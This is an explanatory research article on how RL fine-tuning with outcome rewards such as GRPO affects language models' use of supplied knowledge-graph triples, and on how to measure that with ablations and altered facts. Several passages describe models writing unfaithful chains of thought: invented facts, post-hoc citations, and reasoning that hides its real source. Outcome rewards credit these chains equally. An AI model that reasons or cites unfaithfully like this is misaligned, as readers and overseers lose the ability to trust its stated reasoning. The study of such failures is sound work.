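# Does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning make language models rely less on knowledge-graph facts in their context, and where do invented facts in their reasoning come from?

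## What does it mean for a model to rely on facts it was given?

A large language model is a program that generates text one word-fragment at a time, using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on a very large body of text. The weights hold a lot of information about the world, so the model can often answer a factual question without being given any other information. Users can also supply relevant facts with the question, which they do because the weights go out of date and lack private information. The model may then use the supplied facts, answer from its weights anyway, or make something up.

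Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train most models that reason at length before they answer. It is unclear whether this training makes the models rely more or less on the facts they are given, partly because researchers measure reliance in different ways.

### Knowledge graphs and how their facts reach a model

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, call the definition contentious and adopt an inclusive one: a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes represent entities such as people and places and whose links represent relations between them. The smallest unit is the triple, which records one fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). In RDF, the web's standard format for such data, a graph is a set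 of triples (W3C, *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, 2026).

Some questions need one triple. A multi-hop question needs several in sequence, because the object of one is the subject of the next. Take the question "Which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace?" and a graph that offers four triples:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, lies on, Vistula)
- (Marie Curie, married to, Pierre Curie)
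- (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris)

The answer requires two hops, from Marie Curie to Warsaw and from Warsaw to the Vistula. The two triples about Pierre Curie are true but don't help answer the question, and a careless reader could take Paris from them by mistake.

Facts like these can reach the model in its prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing. A graph usually holds far more triples about an entity than fit in a prompt, and most of them are irrelevant to the question and can mislead the model. The method in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) therefore turns the triples into text, ranks them by similarity to the question and puts only the top few in the prompt.

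The other route is a tool call, in which the model writes a query in the middle of its reasoning, software runs it on the graph and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, give their model four commands. Two list the relations that lead out of an entity or into it, and two list the entities at the other end of a chosen relation. For the river question, the model would look up Marie Curie's relations, follow "born in" to Warsaw, look up Warsaw's relations and follow "lies on" to the Vistula. In their version, many entities appear as codes such as m.0d3k14, and a failed query returns an empty list with no explanation, so a model can go wrong before it has any facts to read. Below, "supplied context" covers both routes.

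Systems can also combine facts from the graph with facts from the model's memory in a single answer. *Think-on-Graph* (2023) gives the example of a question about the majority party in the country that contains Canberra. The graph has no "majority party" relation, but the model finds the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) there and adds Albanese's party from its own memory.

### Memory, reasoning and two kinds of training

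Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what a model can state from its weights (also called parameters) with no facts supplied. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) contrasts this knowledge, which comes from the initial training, with the contextual information a model sees when someone uses it. A closed-book test measures memory alone, while an open-book test supplies material to work from. Models can answer some search questions from memory. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a model after its initial pre-training, tested its search questions with the search tools switched off and discarded every question the model got right at least once in eight attempts, which removed roughly a quarter of the set. Concern about models relying on memory predates the current wave of reinforcement learning. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021)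 swapped the names in source passages to see whether question-answering systems would change their answers, and found over-reliance on memory that varied with the size and type of model.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. The model uses the words it has already written to produce the next one, so it can use an intermediate result such as "Warsaw" in the next step. People also read the chain to find out how the model reached its answer, but this requires more caution.

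Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on worked examples. It adjusts the weights to make the example text more probable, so the model learns to imitate the examples, including how they use facts. Sun and Kazakov began with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples that a rule-based program had generated, each containing queries that follow the correct chain of triples.

In RL fine-tuning, the model generates its own attempts at a question instead of learning to copy example text. A scoring procedure assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In many recent systems, the reward comes from something a computer can check, such as whether a program ran or whether an answer matched the reference. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. Many of the experiments use GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to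 other attempts at the same question. The trainer does not have to specify how the model should reason, which is much of the method's appeal, but this also means the model can reach the answer without using the supplied facts.

### Four chains of thought for one question

Suppose a model receives the river question together with the four triples. Here are four things it might write.

| Chain | Reasoning | Final answer | Exact match |
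|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | "The triples give Warsaw as her birthplace and place Warsaw on the Vistula." | Vistula | 1 |
| Memory | "Maria Skłodowska came from the Polish capital, and that city stands on the Vistula." | Vistula | 1 |
| Kraków | "The triples give Kraków as her birthplace. Kraków lies on the Vistula." | Vistula | 1 |
| Poznań | "The triples give Poznań as her birthplace. Poznań lies on the Warta." | Warta | 0 |

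Exact match, the usual score for such questions, is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer after superficial differences are removed, and 0 otherwise. Sun and Kazakov convert both answers to lower case and strip articles, punctuation and extra spaces, so "The Vistula." and "vistula" match. The score depends only on the final answer, so the Reading, Memory and Kraków chains all score 1. The Kraków chain gives a false birthplace but still reaches the right river, because Kraków lies on the Vistula.

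Models also reach right answers through bad reasoning in practice, as in the Kraków chain. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model news articles and questions about them, and had a larger model judge the results. The judge found 67.4% of the answers faithful to the article, but only 6% of the chains of thought free of unfaithful sentences. Some of those sentences were transitions with little bearing on the answer. When Nie and colleagues counted only the steps that mattered most to the answer, the share of chains without unfaithful steps rose to 39.11%, still well below the share of faithful answers. These results come from one small model and an automated judge, so they give little evidence of how often larger models do the same.

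Graph systems show a similar gap. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that forces a model to write only reasoning paths that exist in the graph. When the restriction was removed, accuracy hardly changed, but far fewer of the correctly answered questions had a valid path.

Sun and Kazakov sort right answers into three groups. An answer is "correct-no-tool" if the model made no query, "correct-via-tool" if it made queries and the answer contains an entity that the graph returned, and "correct-via-memory" if it made queries but the answer contains no such entity. This separates Reading from Memory in many cases, but it would not catch every Kraków chain. If some query had returned the Vistula, the answer would count as "correct-via-tool", whatever the model wrote about Kraków.

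### What "relies less on context" can mean

The claim that training makes a model rely less on its context can mean that the model gains less accuracy from the context, that it follows the context less when context and memory conflict, or that it cites the context less in its reasoning.

Context gain is a model's accuracy with the supplied context minus its accuracy on the same questions without it. For example, a model might answer 50% of questions correctly alone and 80% with the triples, a gain of 30 percentage points. After RL fine-tuning, it might answer 70% correctly alone and 85% with the triples. The gain has halved, yet the model is more accurate in both conditions and may use the triples just as well as before. This could well happen, because RL can improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models on closed-book questions and report average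 relative improvements of about 27%, mostly because the models became more likely to produce correct answers already stored in their weights. A fall in context gain could therefore reflect better recall, worse use of the context, or both.

An experimenter can test whether a model follows its context or its memory by making the two disagree, for example by changing the second triple to (Warsaw, lies on, Danube). A model that follows the context then answers "Danube", and one that falls back on memory answers "Vistula". The context-following rate is how often the model gives the answer that the altered context implies. It is closer than context gain to what most people mean by reliance, but a high rate is not always good, because the context can be wrong. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes training that teaches a model to use helpful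 context and to keep to its remembered answer when the context is misleading.

Citations are the easiest of the three to count and probably the weakest evidence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model which actor plays the Joker in a Batman film. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then copied four words of the model's answer into an unrelated plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there. A model can also use a triple without mentioning it. The Memory chain in the table might come from a model that took "Vistula" from the triples and then wrote an explanation in other terms.

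After training, a model could show a smaller context gain but follow altered triples as often as before and cite them more, so we can't infer the other two results from measuring only one.

### Invented facts and two meanings of faithfulness

An unsupported fact is a statement in the reasoning that the supplied context does not contain or imply, whether or not it is true. An invented fact is unsupported and also false. The Memory chain depends on Warsaw being the Polish capital, which is true but appears in none of the four triples, so it is unsupported but not invented. The claim that Marie Curie was born in Kraków is invented. A false claim about the source also counts as invented. If a model wrote that the triples list Warsaw as Poland's capital, that claim would be invented even though Warsaw is the capital. A model that repeats the altered triple about the Danube states something false,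 but its context supports the statement, so the statement is neither unsupported nor invented.

Many papers call most of this "hallucination", so their figures can combine different kinds of failure. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators found hallucinations in an average of 29.65% of responses from three systems that place retrieved triples in the prompt. One response answered a question about a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples identified MarketMakers as such a conference, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo because the name sounded business-focused. The annotators counted a response as hallucinated if at least one factual statement contradicted, or lacked support from, either the objective facts or the retrieved triples. On a strict reading, this rule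 would count both the Memory chain and the Kraków chain as hallucinations. The 29.65% therefore does not estimate how often models invent facts, and the study did not test how RL affects the rate.

"Faithfulness" is similarly ambiguous, with two meanings that matter here. One is faithfulness to the context, which is how Nie and colleagues use the word. Reasoning is faithful in this sense if the supplied facts support what it states, and anyone with the triples and the chain of thought can check this.

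The other meaning, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) uses, is that the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought, and as unfaithful when the prompt also affects the answer directly, in which case the chain may be only a plausible story. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took their answer from a hint in the prompt and never mentioned the hint. It also reviews findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

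Either kind of faithfulness can occur without the other. The Reading chain is faithful to the triples, but the model may have started with "Vistula" from memory and written the rest to justify it. The Kraków chain is unfaithful to the triples, yet it may accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the question of Germany's capital to show that a correct citation doesn't prove the model used the document. A model that reads "Berlin" in a document and cites it produces the same output as a model that already knew the answer and looked for a document that agreed. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check the first two conditions from the output, but checking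 the third requires an experiment that changes what the model sees. Similarly, an answer is grounded if the supplied facts support it and, as far as such an experiment can show, the model used them to reach it.

### Private and recently changed facts

Reading and remembering both lead to the Vistula in the Marie Curie example, so the difference hardly matters to the person asking, but it matters a great deal to someone whose facts the model could not have learned. Hogan and colleagues distinguish open knowledge graphs, such as Wikidata and DBpedia, from enterprise graphs, which are typically internal to a company and used for purposes such as risk assessment or product search. Open graphs draw on Wikipedia or the work of volunteers, so a model's training data probably included many of the same facts. With a company's private graph, the model has no Memory chain to fall back on. It has to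 read the triples, say that it cannot answer, or invent something, and a good score on public questions may be a poor predictor of which it will do.

Recently changed facts carry a different risk, because the model's memory from training is out of date. Under the W3C standard, a graph is a static snapshot, and adding or removing a triple produces a different graph. The data's owner can make that change in a moment, but the model's weights stay the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of a facility that passes to a new operator. A notice meant for the current operator should go to the new one, even if a saved plan still names the old one. A model that answers from memory would name the old operator, and the answer would look reasonable because it used to be correct. When facts change like this, the context-following rate is the most relevant of the three measures, since every update makes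 the context conflict with the model's memory. With private data, the model may have no remembered answer that conflicts with the context, so the rate of invented facts is the most relevant measure.

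## How can an experiment show that a model used the supplied facts?

An experimenter can test whether a model used a fact by removing or changing the fact and seeing whether the answer changes, which researchers call an ablation. Five kinds are common in work on knowledge graphs. The table applies each to the question about the river that runs through Marie Curie's birthplace. A subgraph is the part of a graph that goes with one question, and the answer path is the set of triples that lead to the answer, here (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, lies on, Vistula).

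| Change | What the model receives | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the context | The question alone | How much the triples add to what the model remembers |
| Remove the answer path | Only the two triples about Pierre Curie | Whether the model needs the triples that lead to the answer |
| Swap the subgraph | Four triples about something else, such as a football club | Whether the content of the triples matters, with their number held constant |
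| Alter a triple | (Warsaw, lies on, Danube) in place of the true triple | Whether the model follows the context or its memory when they disagree |
| Add distractors | The four original triples and forty irrelevant ones | Whether irrelevant facts mislead the model |

Each of these tests measures a model at one point in time, so the experimenter has to run them on the same model before and after RL to find out what the training changed.

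### Removing the context

The simplest test measures the context gain, which is how much the model's score improves when it is given the facts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, call this the "context gap". They note that a gap near zero is ambiguous when the model scores badly without the context, because the model may be unable to use the facts. The gap is also near zero when the model already knows the answers.

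Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, found that supplied facts improve accuracy much more when the model has not already learned them. They gave four OpenAI models multiple-choice medical exam questions, with and without facts from a public medical graph. Adding the facts changed each model's accuracy by at most 3.4 points. They then built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases and asked the models about those. The models scored about 22% without the graph, close to chance for four options, and between 98.7% and 100% with it.

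Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose company makes the graph database in the test, conclude that a graph helps only when it holds facts that the model doesn't have. Their benchmark mixes questions about textbook facts with questions about fictional ones. On 24 textbook facts, every model scored 100% both with and without the graph. The graph could not have raised these scores, so they don't show whether the models read the triples or ignored them. The fictional facts are more informative because they show that the same models can read triples when they can't answer without them.

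Recent facts are a poor substitute for fictional ones. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training, and the models matched drugs to diseases correctly about 84% of the time without the graph. Drug names follow conventions that hint at their use, so the models could often infer the answer. An experimenter therefore has to measure what a model can answer without the supplied facts, rather than assume it from the facts' dates. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) does this for its fictional passages and confirms that the untrained model does no better than chance on them.

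### Removing or replacing some of the triples

A context gain shows that something in the context helped, but it doesn't show which triples did. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30% of the triples supplied with each of 1,050 questions. They chose the triples at random, by type of relation, by closeness to the entity in the question, or by closeness to the answer. They measured F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the reference answer it covers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, removing random triples lowered F1 by 11.1 points out of 100, and removing triples near the answer lowered it by 21.3. Removing triples near the answer lowered F1 the most in all thirteen systems, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing triples around the entity in the question usually lowered F1 only a little, and one older system improved by 24.1 points,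 perhaps because it had fewer distracting triples.

These losses show that the systems depended on something close to the answer, but it may have been only the answer's name. In the river example, removing (Warsaw, lies on, Vistula) also removes the only mention of the Vistula, so a model that had followed both triples would fail, and so would a model that had picked the only river in the prompt. Removing (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) instead would help to distinguish the two models, because the second could still pick the Vistula.

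When removing a triple doesn't change the answer, the result is no easier to interpret. The missing fact might have come from the model's memory, or another triple might have carried the same information. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) asked three models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science, each with a graph of 15 to 18 triples. Eight triples often led to much the same proposal as the full graph, and a random selection could also come close if it was large enough. Outputs written without the graph also mentioned many of its entities, so overlap between an output and a graph is weak evidence that the model used the graph. Sourav and colleagues added a measure that scores every output, including those written without a graph, against the same full graph.

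*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, September 2026) separates the answer path from the triples around it more cleanly. It covers 16 experiments and 30,841 trials on 125 questions about Wikidata entities, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Each question came with a database query that computes its answer, so Canedo could identify the answer path exactly. He then added true facts about nearby entities to make a subgraph of 50 triples.

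In the distractor test, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced an increasing share of the other triples, from none to all, with triples from an unrelated question, keeping the total at 50. Replacing all of them changed F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, by +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. Strong memory could have hidden an effect, so Canedo looked separately at 48 questions that the models could not answer alone. The change there was +0.015, and its interval also included zero. However, Canedo ran this test on only four of the six models, and the answer path made up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so about half the triples were still relevant even when all the others were replaced.

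Removing the answer path lowered F1 far more. When Canedo replaced the subgraph with one from another question, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 under a prompt that told the models to use only the provided facts, and from 0.627 to 0.231 under a prompt that let them add their own knowledge. This condition is called "answer path removed", but it also removes all the other relevant triples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing the path. The remaining accuracy under the second prompt came almost entirely from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could answer without supplied facts and 0.006 on those they could not.

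So these models coped well with irrelevant triples as long as the right ones were also present, but without the right ones they could rely only on memory. Canedo tested only the finished models, so the experiments can't show whether this was equally true before RL training.

### Altering a triple so that it contradicts memory

Swapping the subgraph removes the answer from the context, whereas an altered triple, such as the one that puts Warsaw on the Danube, supplies a different answer. *Encode Once, Answer Many* alters facts in passages of text. It makes two copies of a passage, identical except for one fact that has a different made-up value in each, and asks the same question about both. For the river question, one copy might place Warsaw on the "Velm" and the other on the "Ostra". A model could not produce both answers from memory, so if it gives the right name for each copy, it must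 have taken the names from the context.

The ClashEval benchmark altered facts in text documents. Dell'Oro's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, adapts that method to whole graphs. Dell'Oro took 1,462 questions from WebQSP, a standard set of questions about a public knowledge graph, and changed the correct answers wherever they occurred in the graph. The changes had four levels: slight, significant, comical, and a meaningless string of eight characters. A model's answer counts as adherent if it matches the altered graph, resistant if it matches the original fact, and incorrect if it matches neither.

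The test used two established systems, Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) and Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR). In both, a small fine-tuned model finds paths in the graph and a general model reads the paths and answers. These are the results with GPT-4.1-nano as the general model:

| Alteration | System | Adherent | Resistant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | GCR | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Slight | RoG | 50% | 21% | 30% |
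| Significant | GCR | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Significant | RoG | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| Comical | GCR | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| Comical | RoG | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Meaningless string | GCR | 24% | 21% | 55% |
| Meaningless string | RoG | 7% | 35% | 58% |

The adherent share differs slightly from the context-following rate because it includes questions that the model could not have answered from memory and questions for which the system found no correct path. Dell'Oro also reports the share for only those questions that the model answered correctly on its own and for which it received a correct path. On slightly altered graphs, that share was 72% with GCR and 57% with RoG. Both systems used the same general model, so the context-following rate depends partly on how a system finds and presents the facts. Measuring how RL changes the rate therefore requires giving the model identical triples before and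 after training.

Counting incorrect answers separately from resistant ones would help explain a drop in a model's adherent share after RL. More resistant answers would mean that the model was falling back on memory, while more incorrect answers might mean that it was reading badly or inventing things. Poor retrieval explains only some of the failures in Dell'Oro's test, because on the altered graphs the general model had received a correct path before giving between 70% and 86% of its non-adherent answers.

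A low adherent share for meaningless strings is weak evidence of how a model would treat a plausible update, because the model may reject the context when a river's name is as implausible as "a91f03bc". ClashEval also found that models preferred the context less as the alterations grew larger.

### Separating the effect of RL from the effect of the facts

Papers that train models on knowledge graphs usually include an ablation of RL, but it tends not to show whether the model used the supplied facts. In *GRAIL*, Chang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to explore a graph, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. On ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-hop questions, the full system answered 23.62% correctly, and a version without the RL stage answered 13.39%. Both versions had the graph, so the comparison shows that RL improved the system but not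 whether the gain came from better exploration of the graph, better reading of it or better recall.

Chang and colleagues also report that the fully trained model scored 10.17% without the graph, which gives it a context gain of 13.45 points. They do not report a score without the graph for the version that had only supervised training, so their results cannot show whether RL changed the gain. If that version would have scored close to zero, its gain was about 13 points and RL left the gain about the same. If it would have scored 10%, its gain was about 3 points and RL raised the gain by about 10.

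Other papers on graphs also ablate one component at a time. *Reasoning by Exploration* (2025) compares its full system with one that had only supervised training, and reports that RL helped most on graphs not seen in training. *KBQA-R1* (2025) removes the component that looks up relations in the graph, which lowers F1 by about 18%, and separately removes the supervised stage before RL. These ablations can show which parts of a system are worth keeping, but testing whether RL changed a model's reliance on the graph requires varying both the training and the context in the same experiment.

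The full design needs five models, all from the same starting point:

- the model before RL
- the model after RL on questions alone
- the model after RL on the same questions with triples
- the model after supervised fine-tuning on questions alone
- the model after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions with triples

The experimenter then tests each of them without triples, with correct triples and with altered triples, for fifteen results in total. Comparing an RL-trained model with the starting model shows what the training changed. Comparing the two RL-trained models shows whether it matters that triples were present in training. It could matter because a model given no triples during RL could not earn reward by reading them, while one that always had them may have needed little recall to earn it.

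The experiment includes supervised models because any further training might change how much a model relies on the supplied facts. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found, in a synthetic setting, that supervised fine-tuning on counterfactual questions quickly made a model rely too much on its context. If an RL-trained model and a supervised model shift by the same amount, the cause is probably the questions, the triples or the extra training rather than the rewards. For a close comparison, the supervised models could learn from the starting model's own correct attempts, so that all the models would see the same questions and similar text.

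Earlier studies of supervised training have done much of this. *DisentQA* (2022) trained question-answering models on different mixtures of contexts and tested them with correct, altered, random and empty ones. Some models learned to give one answer from the context and another from memory, but the answer meant to come from memory still changed with the context. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) compares supervised training with context to training without it, and includes about 29,000 examples in which a made-up passage supports a false answer. For RL on knowledge graphs, Sun and Kazakov's tests with and without tools provide some of the fifteen results.

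### Why a smaller gain may not mean worse reading

The crossed design gives a context gain, G, for each model. The change that RL causes in it is:

ΔG = G after RL − G before RL

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Without context | With context | G | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 50% |
| After RL | 60% | 78% | 18 points | 45% |

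ΔG is −12 points only because accuracy rose by 20 points without the context and by 8 points with it. Before RL, the model got 60% of the questions wrong without the context, and adding the context cut that error rate by half. After RL, it got 40% wrong without the context, and adding the context cut that rate by 45%. On this measure, the model's use of the context barely changed. Its context-following rate could be 65% both before and after RL, since none of the figures in the table depend on how the model responds to altered triples.

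This is the ceiling problem, and it is serious for any study of RL because RL often improves recall. Dividing the gain by the headroom helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the questions the model still can't answer from recall after RL may be harder or easier to answer from the context than those it learned to recall.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and adding the context never makes the model miss one it would have answered correctly alone. Before RL, the model fails 60 questions alone but answers 30 of those correctly with the context. RL then teaches it to recall the answers to 20 of the 60, and with the context it now answers 18 of the remaining 40. If the 20 all come from the 30 it could already answer with the context, then it could previously answer only 10 of the remaining 40 that way, so it has become better at using the context. If the 20 all come from the 30 it could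 not answer even with the context, then it could previously answer 30 of the remaining 40 with the context, so it has become much worse at using it. The percentages in the table are the same in both cases.

An experimenter can tell these cases apart by comparing the gain from context on questions that neither the original model nor the RL-tuned one can answer without it. Each question needs several attempts without context, since one failure doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. Fictional or private facts are better still, because they keep both models' accuracy without context close to chance, so the largest possible gain is about the same before and after RL.

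### How prompts and scoring can distort the gain

The gain also depends on what the prompt tells the model to do when it has no facts. Canedo measured this by replacing the triples with the words "No facts are available". When the prompt told the models to answer using only the provided facts, F1 was 0.035, and a rewording of that instruction gave a similar score, 0.019. When the prompt told them to answer to the best of their knowledge, F1 was 0.299. The models therefore knew much more than the lower scores suggest, and under the "only the provided facts" instruction they mostly seem to have complied and declined to answer.

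An early version of Canedo's analysis gave the strict prompt to models that had the triples but left out the restriction for models that had none. The triples appeared to help with questions of one or two hops but to lower F1 by 0.082 at three hops and by 0.338 at four. Canedo first took this as evidence that graphs written out as text interfere with multi-hop reasoning, but later retracted the finding. The comparison mixed the effect of the facts with the effect of the instruction, because only the models without triples were allowed to use their memory.

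With the strict prompt in both conditions, the triples raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. At four hops the estimated gain was 0.147, but it came from only 12 questions and was not statistically significant. The decline with depth is also hard to interpret, because all the longer questions came from a different benchmark, in which only 16 of the 43 subgraphs contained the answer. For example, when asked where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the models received triples about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond. The retraction also leaves open whether triples can hurt a model that is free to use its memory. In the available four-hop comparison, F1 was 0.425 with triples and 0.545 without, which suggests that they might, but the prompts were not matched there either.

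Using the same prompt in both conditions makes the comparison fair, but the prompt's wording still determines what the comparison measures. If both conditions use the strict prompt, the gain is that of a model told not to use its memory. This helps to explain why Canedo found large gains on public facts while Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose models could answer from memory when they had no graph, found almost none. The wording also matters in studies of RL. If training made a model follow the strict instruction less closely, the model would answer more questions from memory when it had no triples, and G would fall even though its knowledge and its reading of the triples had not changed. A study should therefore measure G under a strict prompt and again under one that allows memory, each time with the same prompt in both conditions.

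Canedo also tried to measure how much the strict instruction hurts performance when the triples are correct, but the result depended on the scoring method. The strict prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the other prompt let the models write freely. The scoring program looked for that line and used a fallback method when it was missing. The strict prompt lowered F1 by 0.045 with the fallback on and raised it by 0.039 with the fallback off. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same stored answers, so more data would not have resolved the disagreement. The two results differed because of 76 answers, all written under the freer prompt, that only the fallback could read.

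RL fine-tuning could easily cause the same problem, because it often rewards a model for putting its answer in a fixed format. The scoring program may then be able to parse more of the trained model's answers than the untrained model's, and the study would record better formatting as better accuracy. If the untrained model's format also depended on whether triples were supplied, the error would affect ΔG.

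### A checklist of controls

Several other errors in these studies would be easy to repeat in a study of RL. An experiment that compares models before and after training should do at least the following:

- Use the same prompt with and without triples, and change nothing in it except the facts.
- Check the scoring by hand, on answers from every model and condition. Dell'Oro inspected 100 answers that the scoring had marked wrong and found that 44 were acceptable answers that the reference list had left out or had out of date. Wang and colleagues scored four of their models both by exact wording and by meaning, and the losses from removing triples changed by about one point at most.
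- Give every model enough room to finish. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini returned nothing in 971 of Canedo's trials because they had used up their limit of 2,048 word-fragments on reasoning, and Canedo had to run those trials again with a higher limit. RL can lengthen a model's reasoning, so a tight limit could penalise the trained model alone.
- Use the same questions in every condition. Canedo at first found an F1 of 0.591 with the answer path alone and 0.737 with 25 triples, which suggested that extra triples helped. But the condition with 25 triples had left out many of the harder questions. On the 77 questions that all the conditions shared, the scores were 0.752 and 0.737.
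- Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. Two RL runs from the same starting model can end up with different habits, and testing one of them on more questions will not reveal this.
- Report a paired interval for ΔG. This means calculating the change for each question, and then estimating how much the average would vary with a different sample of questions. Small samples can be very misleading: in a pilot with eight questions, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru saw gains that fell steadily from +25 points for their weakest model to −12.5 for their strongest, and the pattern vanished when they used 200.

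## When does the reward push a model towards the supplied facts or away from them?

An outcome reward is the same whether a model gets a correct answer from the supplied triples or from memory. Training can still change how often the model uses the triples, because one source may produce correct answers more often than the other. Whether and how quickly this happens depends on how the training method converts rewards into weight updates.

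### How GRPO turns scores into training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper way to train a model on mathematics problems. The standard method at the time also trained a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of a group of attempts instead. One round works like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
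2. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, r. Under an outcome reward, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer calculates each attempt's advantage, A, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

   A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Every word-fragment in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.
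5. The trainer adjusts the weights to make fragments with a positive advantage more probable and fragments with a negative advantage less probable.
6. The adjusted model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Two safeguards keep the changes small. Clipping limits how much one round can change the probability of a fragment, and the KL penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. Some versions of GRPO leave out the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation.

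The trainer adjusts the probability of the model's own words and can leave out text that came from elsewhere. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) excludes both the prompt and the passages that a search tool returns. If the answer was right, this kind of training reinforces whatever the model wrote after seeing the supplied facts, but it doesn't teach the model to reproduce them.

### A group of eight attempts

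Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace, with the four triples in its prompt. In four attempts it reads the triples and answers correctly, in two it answers correctly from memory, and in two it answers incorrectly. The mean reward is 6/8, or 0.75. Subtracting the mean gives each of the six correct attempts an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and each of the two incorrect ones 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, changes these to +0.58 and −1.73.

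All six right attempts get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't distinguish reading from remembering. Cheng and colleagues point out that the same is true of search, where a reward for the answer alone gives equal credit to answers from memory, answers from retrieved evidence, and answers the model recalled after a needless search. *AWM* (2026), which describes a training method for agents that answer questions about long documents, simulated thousands of groups of eight. With a reward for the answer alone, right answers fell into the same category whether or not the agent's own notes supported them.

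The group can still push the model towards one habit, because the wrong attempts also count. The table shows the total advantage for each habit, before the division, for the different ways the two wrong attempts can fail.

| The two wrong attempts | Right answers from reading | Right answers from memory | Total advantage, reading | Total advantage, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both misread the triples | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
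| One misread, one misremembered | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both misremembered | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +1 | −1 |

In the first row, the update favours memory because memory was right every time, even though reading produced twice as many right answers. If all eight attempts had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

### The two-strategy case

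The same calculation works for any mixture of the two habits. Let p be the share of attempts that read the context, q_c their success rate, and q_m the success rate of the attempts that use memory. The average reward is then:

R = p·q_c + (1 − p)·q_m

Subtracting R from each success rate gives the average advantage of each strategy:

- reading: q_c − R = (1 − p)(q_c − q_m)
- memory: q_m − R = −p(q_c − q_m)

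If a strategy grows in proportion to both its current share and its average advantage, the share that reads changes as follows:

change in p ∝ p(1 − p)(q_c − q_m)

The direction in which the reward pushes the model depends only on which strategy succeeds more often. The factor p(1 − p) sets the speed, which is greatest when the model uses each strategy half the time. A strategy that appears in 1% of attempts grows about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in 50%, and a strategy that never appears can't grow.

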